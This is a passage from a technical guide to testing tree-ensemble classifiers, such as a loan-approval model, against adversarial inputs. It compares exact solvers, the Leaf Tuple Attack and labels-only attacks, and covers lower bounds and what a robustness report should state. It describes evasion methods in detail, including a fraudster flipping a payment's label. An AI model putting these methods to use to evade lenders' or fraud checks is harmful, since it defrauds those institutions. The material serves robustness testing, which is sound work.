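- b ≤ I36 ≤ 1 − c and d ≤ I50 ≤ 1 − e, which do the same for the income tests.

The leaf variables may take any value between 0 and 1, but once the tests are fixed, the constraints force one leaf to 1 and the others to 0. The solver therefore has fewer yes-or-no choices to try.

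The label constraint gives each approving leaf the value 1 and each refusing leaf the value −1, and requires

a + b − c + d − e ≥ 0

In an ensemble, this sum runs over the leaves of all the trees, weighted by their actual values.

The last part is the squared distance, which the solver minimises:

1.44 D + H + 0.36 I36 + 3.64 I50

The debt row cuts debt to 8, for a squared distance of 1.2² = 1.44. The income row raises income to 50, for a squared distance of 2² = 4. The owner row changes housing, which adds 1, and raises income to 36, which adds 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 1.36. The owner row is therefore the closest of the three, at a distance of √1.36 ≈ 1.17.

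The programme needs only small adjustments for the other norms. For L1, the weights are distances instead of squared distances. For L∞, the programme minimises an added variable that must be at least as large as the change in every column.

Kantchelian and colleagues also keep one-hot groups valid by requiring exactly one column in each group to be 1. A tester should include such rules whenever the attack has to follow them. On the tree that counts any housing value above 0.3 as "own", a solver allowed to use fractions would report a minimum of about 0.67, and an attack that found the true minimum of 1.17 would look 1.7 times too large. Some rules, such as the one for a debt-to-income ratio, don't fit directly into a linear programme.

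### Why the problem is hard

An exact search can take a very long time because the problem it solves includes 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each made of three yes-or-no statements, and solving it means deciding whether some set of answers makes at least one statement true in every clause.

Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree for each clause. In a puzzle with 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 if all three statements in its clause are false, and 1 otherwise. The trees add up to 13 if every clause holds, and to at most −13 + 12 = −1 if any clause fails. Finding any input with a positive total therefore solves the puzzle.

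Finding an adversarial row at any distance is NP-complete. A proposed row is quick to check, but the search is among the hardest problems with that property, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Finding the nearest adversarial row is at least as hard in the worst case.

Finding the true minimum for a trained ensemble is often much easier than in the worst case. In tests by Zhang and colleagues using L∞ distance, the solver took 0.013 seconds per row on the breast cancer model, about six minutes on handwritten digits and 52 minutes on HIGGS. But when Kantchelian and colleagues trained one model to resist attacks, their solver had not finished with it after a day.

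A tester shouldn't drop the rows that the solver fails to finish, because the attack may also do badly on them. These solvers track the best row found so far and a lower bound on the minimum distance, so even an unfinished run gives a range for the minimum. The tester can also give the solver the attack's result as a first solution, which lets it discard every option farther away.

Comparing exact figures with inexact ones can also mislead. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6, and the two tree ensembles were the most fragile under all four norms. The researchers computed the exact minimum for the trees, the linear models and an ensemble of linear classifiers. For a neural network and a support vector machine, they used approximate attacks, which can only overstate the minimum. The trees were more fragile than the other models with exact minimums,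 but the gap between them and the neural network may be smaller than it looks.

### The Leaf Tuple Attack

The Leaf Tuple Attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed as a faster alternative to the exact programme, describes a row by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All rows with the same list fill one box and get the same label. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random adversarial row and bisect towards the original.
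2. List the boxes that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf, leaving out combinations that contradict themselves.
3. Among the boxes with the wanted label, move to the one whose nearest point is closest to the original row.
4. Repeat until no neighbouring box is closer. Then change a few columns at random, and continue if one of 300 such tries gives a closer adversarial row.

The published version does this from 20 random starts and keeps the best result.

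The attack is fast because a tree can stop the row from moving closer to the original only if the row lies at the edge of that tree's leaf. On the digits model, each step had about 368 neighbouring boxes, but checking them all took about as much work as one ordinary prediction, because switching one tree to a different leaf changes only one term in the sum.

The attack can still stop at a local minimum. Suppose the model for renters is the sum of two trees, and the lender approves positive totals. One tree adds 2 if income is at least 50 and subtracts 1 otherwise. The other adds 2 if debt is at most 8 and subtracts 1 otherwise. From (50, 20, rent), changing the debt leaf keeps the approval but raises the distance to 2.33, and changing the income leaf loses the approval. The attack has to change both leaves at once to reach a distance of 1.20. If a single tree made the same decisions, changing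 one leaf would be enough, so the result can depend on how the model divides its decisions among trees.

On HIGGS, without the random changes in step 4, the attack's final row differed from the exact solution in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changing up to eight trees at a time would have closed the gap for about half of the rows.

The full attack came close to the minimum much more often than labels-only attacks. Across nine datasets, its average L∞ distances were 1.0 to 2.2 times the exact ones on boosted trees and at most 1.2 times on random forests. On the digits model, it took 0.24 seconds per row. If it finds a closer row than the labels-only attack did, the labels-only result is too large, but if it doesn't, the true minimum may still be lower than both results.

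### How far off the labels-only attacks were

The most striking figures from this comparison are for L∞ distance on a boosted-tree model of MNIST, the handwritten digits, with ten classes and 200 trees per class. Sign-OPT's average perturbation was 13.93 times the exact minimum, and HopSkipJump's was 8.36 times. Dividing the other averages in the same way gives:

| Data | Columns | Sign-OPT, L∞ | HopSkipJump, L∞ | Sign-OPT, L2 | HopSkipJump, L2 |
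|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 12 | 13 |
| Clothing images | 784 | 12 | 5.0 | 18 | 12 |
| All ten digits | 784 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 28 | 34 |

On the three remaining datasets, Sign-OPT's L∞ ratio was 1.7 for forest cover, 2.3 for HIGGS and about 16 for web spam, where HopSkipJump did worse. The small tables have ratios below 2, and all the large ratios come from data with at least 254 columns. The factors of 14 and 8 are therefore poor estimates of the ratio for a loan table with 20 columns, although the models also differed in their number of trees.

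Both attacks minimise L2 distance in their basic form, yet the L2 ratios on the ten digits are two to four times as large as the L∞ ratios, so a mismatch of norms doesn't explain the gap on images. The L2 comparison is also fairer, because its exact average isn't limited to 50 rows.

The number of starts explains some of the difference between the attacks, since Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump each had one start and the Leaf Tuple Attack had 20. But when BOSH searched from a pool of starts on another boosted digits model, it cut the average distance by only 24%. A similar cut would leave Sign-OPT's L∞ ratio above 10.

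The query budget probably explains less. Zhang and colleagues give no totals, but they list 100 to 632 queries per iteration for HopSkipJump. The attack uses 100√t queries at iteration t, so 632 corresponds to iteration 40, which implies a total of about 17,000 queries per row. OPT's distances on a boosted digit classifier had almost stopped falling by that many queries.

Small leftover edits are a more likely cause. The column-by-column search with full knowledge of the trees reached an average L2 distance of 0.229 on this digits model, compared with 1.20 for Sign-OPT and 1.45 for HopSkipJump. Although simple, the search returns each column to its original value or to the nearest threshold that matters. A labels-only attack can imitate this by bisecting one column at a time, which takes about 200 queries for a pass over 20 columns. Neither Sign-OPT nor HopSkipJump included such a pass in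 this comparison.

These ratios divide one average by another, so they can hide large errors on fragile rows. Suppose two rows have exact minima of 1.0 and 0.1, and an attack finds 1.1 and 0.4. The averages differ by a factor of only 1.4, but the second result is four times the minimum. A tester who has exact minima should calculate the ratio for each row, then report the median ratio and the share of rows within, say, 10% of the minimum.

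### Solving many rows of the same model

Measuring how close an attack comes to the true minimum usually takes hundreds of exact solutions for one model. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) use earlier solutions to speed up later ones in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They found that adversarial rows for a given ensemble tend to change the same few columns. On handwritten digits and web spam, fewer than 10% of the columns changed in more than 5% of the 10,000 exact solutions.

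The method first runs on five batches of 100 rows and counts how often each column changes. It starts with the most frequently changed 5% of columns and tests whether a search limited to them would miss too many adversarial rows. If so, it expands the set, up to 40% of all columns. For every later row, it freezes the columns outside this set at their original values and removes the branches that the row can no longer reach, which leaves the solver a smaller problem.

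The restricted search was on average nine times as fast as the full search and found an adversarial row for about 90% of the rows that had one within the size limit. If it fails or runs out of time on a row, the tester can run the full search instead. With this fallback, the method was still four times as fast on average and missed none of the rows that the full search would have found.

With the fallback, the method keeps the full search's success rate at a fixed size limit, but it can report larger distances. If the method froze housing in the loan model, it would find the debt row at 1.20 and stop, because it runs the full search only after a failure. If it froze debt as well, it would report 2.00. Cascioli and colleagues acknowledge that distances from this method overstate the true minimum, so a tester who evaluates results by distance still needs the full search.

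A labels-only attack could use the same idea by first testing the columns that earlier adversarial rows changed. No published work appears to have tested this. The approach would probably help most on wide tables, since Cascioli and colleagues saw no consistent speedup on tables with fewer than 25 columns or with only categorical columns.

### When no exact solver is practical

A certified lower bound is the best substitute for the true minimum. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) defines it as a radius within which no adversarial row exists. The smallest change that flips the label must therefore lie between this bound and the size of the change the attack found.

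A simple bound for trees adds up the values of the most favourable leaf that each tree can reach within a given radius. If this total keeps the original label, no row within that radius can change it. The bound can be loose, because the most favourable leaves of two trees may require contradictory incomes. Better methods account for which leaves can occur together.

Veritas, the method in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), calculates an upper bound on the ensemble's output within a radius, then uses bisection to find a large radius that is still safe. In a test on a digits model with 50 trees, each search took ten steps. Veritas's bounds were tighter than those of the rival method Merge in all 12,600 comparisons, but they changed the search path, and so improved the final radius, in only 15.5% of cases.

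How tightly a lower bound limits an attack's possible error depends on the model. On breast cancer, Zhang and colleagues report an average L∞ bound of 0.220, and HopSkipJump's average was 0.256. The attack's result was therefore at most 16% too high on average, which a tester could work out without knowing the exact minimum, 0.222. On web spam, the bound was 0.0002 and HopSkipJump's result was 0.023, so the result could have been more than 100 times the minimum. It was actually about 29 times the minimum. The bounds were also much looser for other norms. On the ten digits, the L1 bound was 0.013 and the exact minimum was 0.207.

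Calculating a bound on the smallest change that flips the label requires access to the model's internals. A tester who sees only labels can restart the search several times and check whether the results agree, but agreement is weak evidence that the search hasn't missed a small region where a smaller change would flip the label.

A second attack is more informative if it searches in a different way. Zhang and colleagues also tested Cube, a random search that uses the classifier's scores and changes a few columns at a time. On the ten digits, its average L∞ distance was 4 times the minimum, compared with 8.4 times for HopSkipJump. On breast cancer, Cube did worse, at 2.4 times the minimum compared with 1.2. The tester should keep the smaller result for each row. If the second attack finds a much smaller change on some rows, the first was far from the minimum on those rows.

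A tester who sees only labels can also train a tree ensemble on rows the service has labelled, compute the exact smallest change that flips the ensemble's label for each test row, and run the labels-only attack on the same ensemble. Comparing the results shows how close the attack gets to the true minimum on a similar table, though not on the service itself. The exact solutions are also worth trying on the service, because each takes only one query to check.

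If the tester owns the model and it is a neural network, a white-box gradient attack on it is a stronger check. The attack has to follow the same validity rules and be able to change categories. One that leaves categories alone, as most of the gradient attacks tested by He and colleagues did, could return the same 2.00 as a labels-only attack even though both missed the owner row.

### Neural tabular models and TabPFN

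Recent evidence on neural tabular models doesn't yet show how close labels-only attacks come to the minimum. TabPFN and the similar model TabICL use a set of labelled rows to classify new rows without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) found both models vulnerable to attacks that alter the rows to be classified. Random forests and XGBoost also misclassified adversarial rows made with these models, as did other neural networks for tables, to a lesser extent. A tester could therefore use such rows as extra candidates or starting rows.

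Djilani also made the models more robust by gradually replacing rows in the context with adversarial ones, without changing the models' weights. A robustness figure for TabPFN therefore applies only to the context the tester used. Two banks with the same copy of TabPFN but different loan records have different decision boundaries.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight disturbances, including poisoned training data and transformed columns. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, but it was also ahead on clean data, by 0.854 to 0.828. Its lead grew under three disturbances and shrank under the other five. None of the disturbances involves searching for the smallest edit that changes a row's label, so the results don't show which model's decision boundary is farther from the data.

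The attack by Kazoom and colleagues changed TabPFN's labels, but their paper gives no perturbation sizes. No published test appears to compare a labels-only attack on TabPFN with a lower bound or a strong white-box attack.

### What a robustness report must state

A report should name the norm, the scaling of each column and the distance assigned to a category change. Kantchelian and colleagues show how much the norm alone can matter. They hardened a boosted model by training it on images with up to 28 altered pixels. The attacks then had to change more pixels to flip a label, but the L1, L2 and L∞ distances were significantly smaller than for the original model. A report that gave only the number of changed pixels would present this as a plain improvement. (Even that improvement is unproven, because the solver didn't finish and they used the best result after an hour.)

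An evaluation should report the share of valid results alongside the success rate. Suppose an attack changes the label of 90 out of 100 rows at a median distance of 0.4, but only 30 of those results are valid, with a median distance of 1.1. Reporting only the 90% success rate and the 0.4 median would make the model look far more fragile than the valid results show.

The median perturbation size should be reported with a measure of spread, such as the quartiles and the lowest tenth. If nine applicants need an edit of 2.0 and one needs only 0.1, the median is 2.0 and the mean is 1.81, and you can't tell from either that a much smaller change would flip one applicant's result. Failed searches should count as larger than every distance found, which still gives a usable median if fewer than half of the searches fail.

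The ranking of two models by attack success rate can depend on the size limit chosen. Suppose the labels of half of model A's rows flip with a change of size 0.1 and the other half at 2.0, while all of model B's flip at 1.0. At a limit of 0.5, the attack succeeds on 50% of A's rows and none of B's, so B looks safer. At a limit of 1.5, the ranking reverses because the attack succeeds on all of B's rows but still only 50% of A's. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the success rate over a range of limits.

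The query count should include every label the attack used, including those for finding starting rows, failed searches and ranking columns. Suppose a tester labels 1,020 records to collect starting rows of a rare class, then uses 500 queries on each of 100 original rows. The average is about 510 queries per row, so leaving out the first step barely changes it. But a fraudster changing the label of just one payment still needs all 1,020 labels first, which brings the total for that payment to 1,520 queries.

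Ranking the columns can take even more queries, and these may go uncounted. Calculating exact SHAP values from labels, as in the three-column loan example, would take about a million queries for 20 columns and a single comparison row. If the ranking came from the model's scores instead, anyone reporting the result should disclose that.

The number of restarts matters most when a tester compares two models or two versions of one model. Suppose a tester attacks the loan model from one starting row, and the smallest change found that flips the label is 2.00. The lender then retrains the model, and the new version makes exactly the same decisions. A second test with 50 starts finds a change of 1.17. If the report omitted the number of starts, retraining would appear to have made the model much more fragile.
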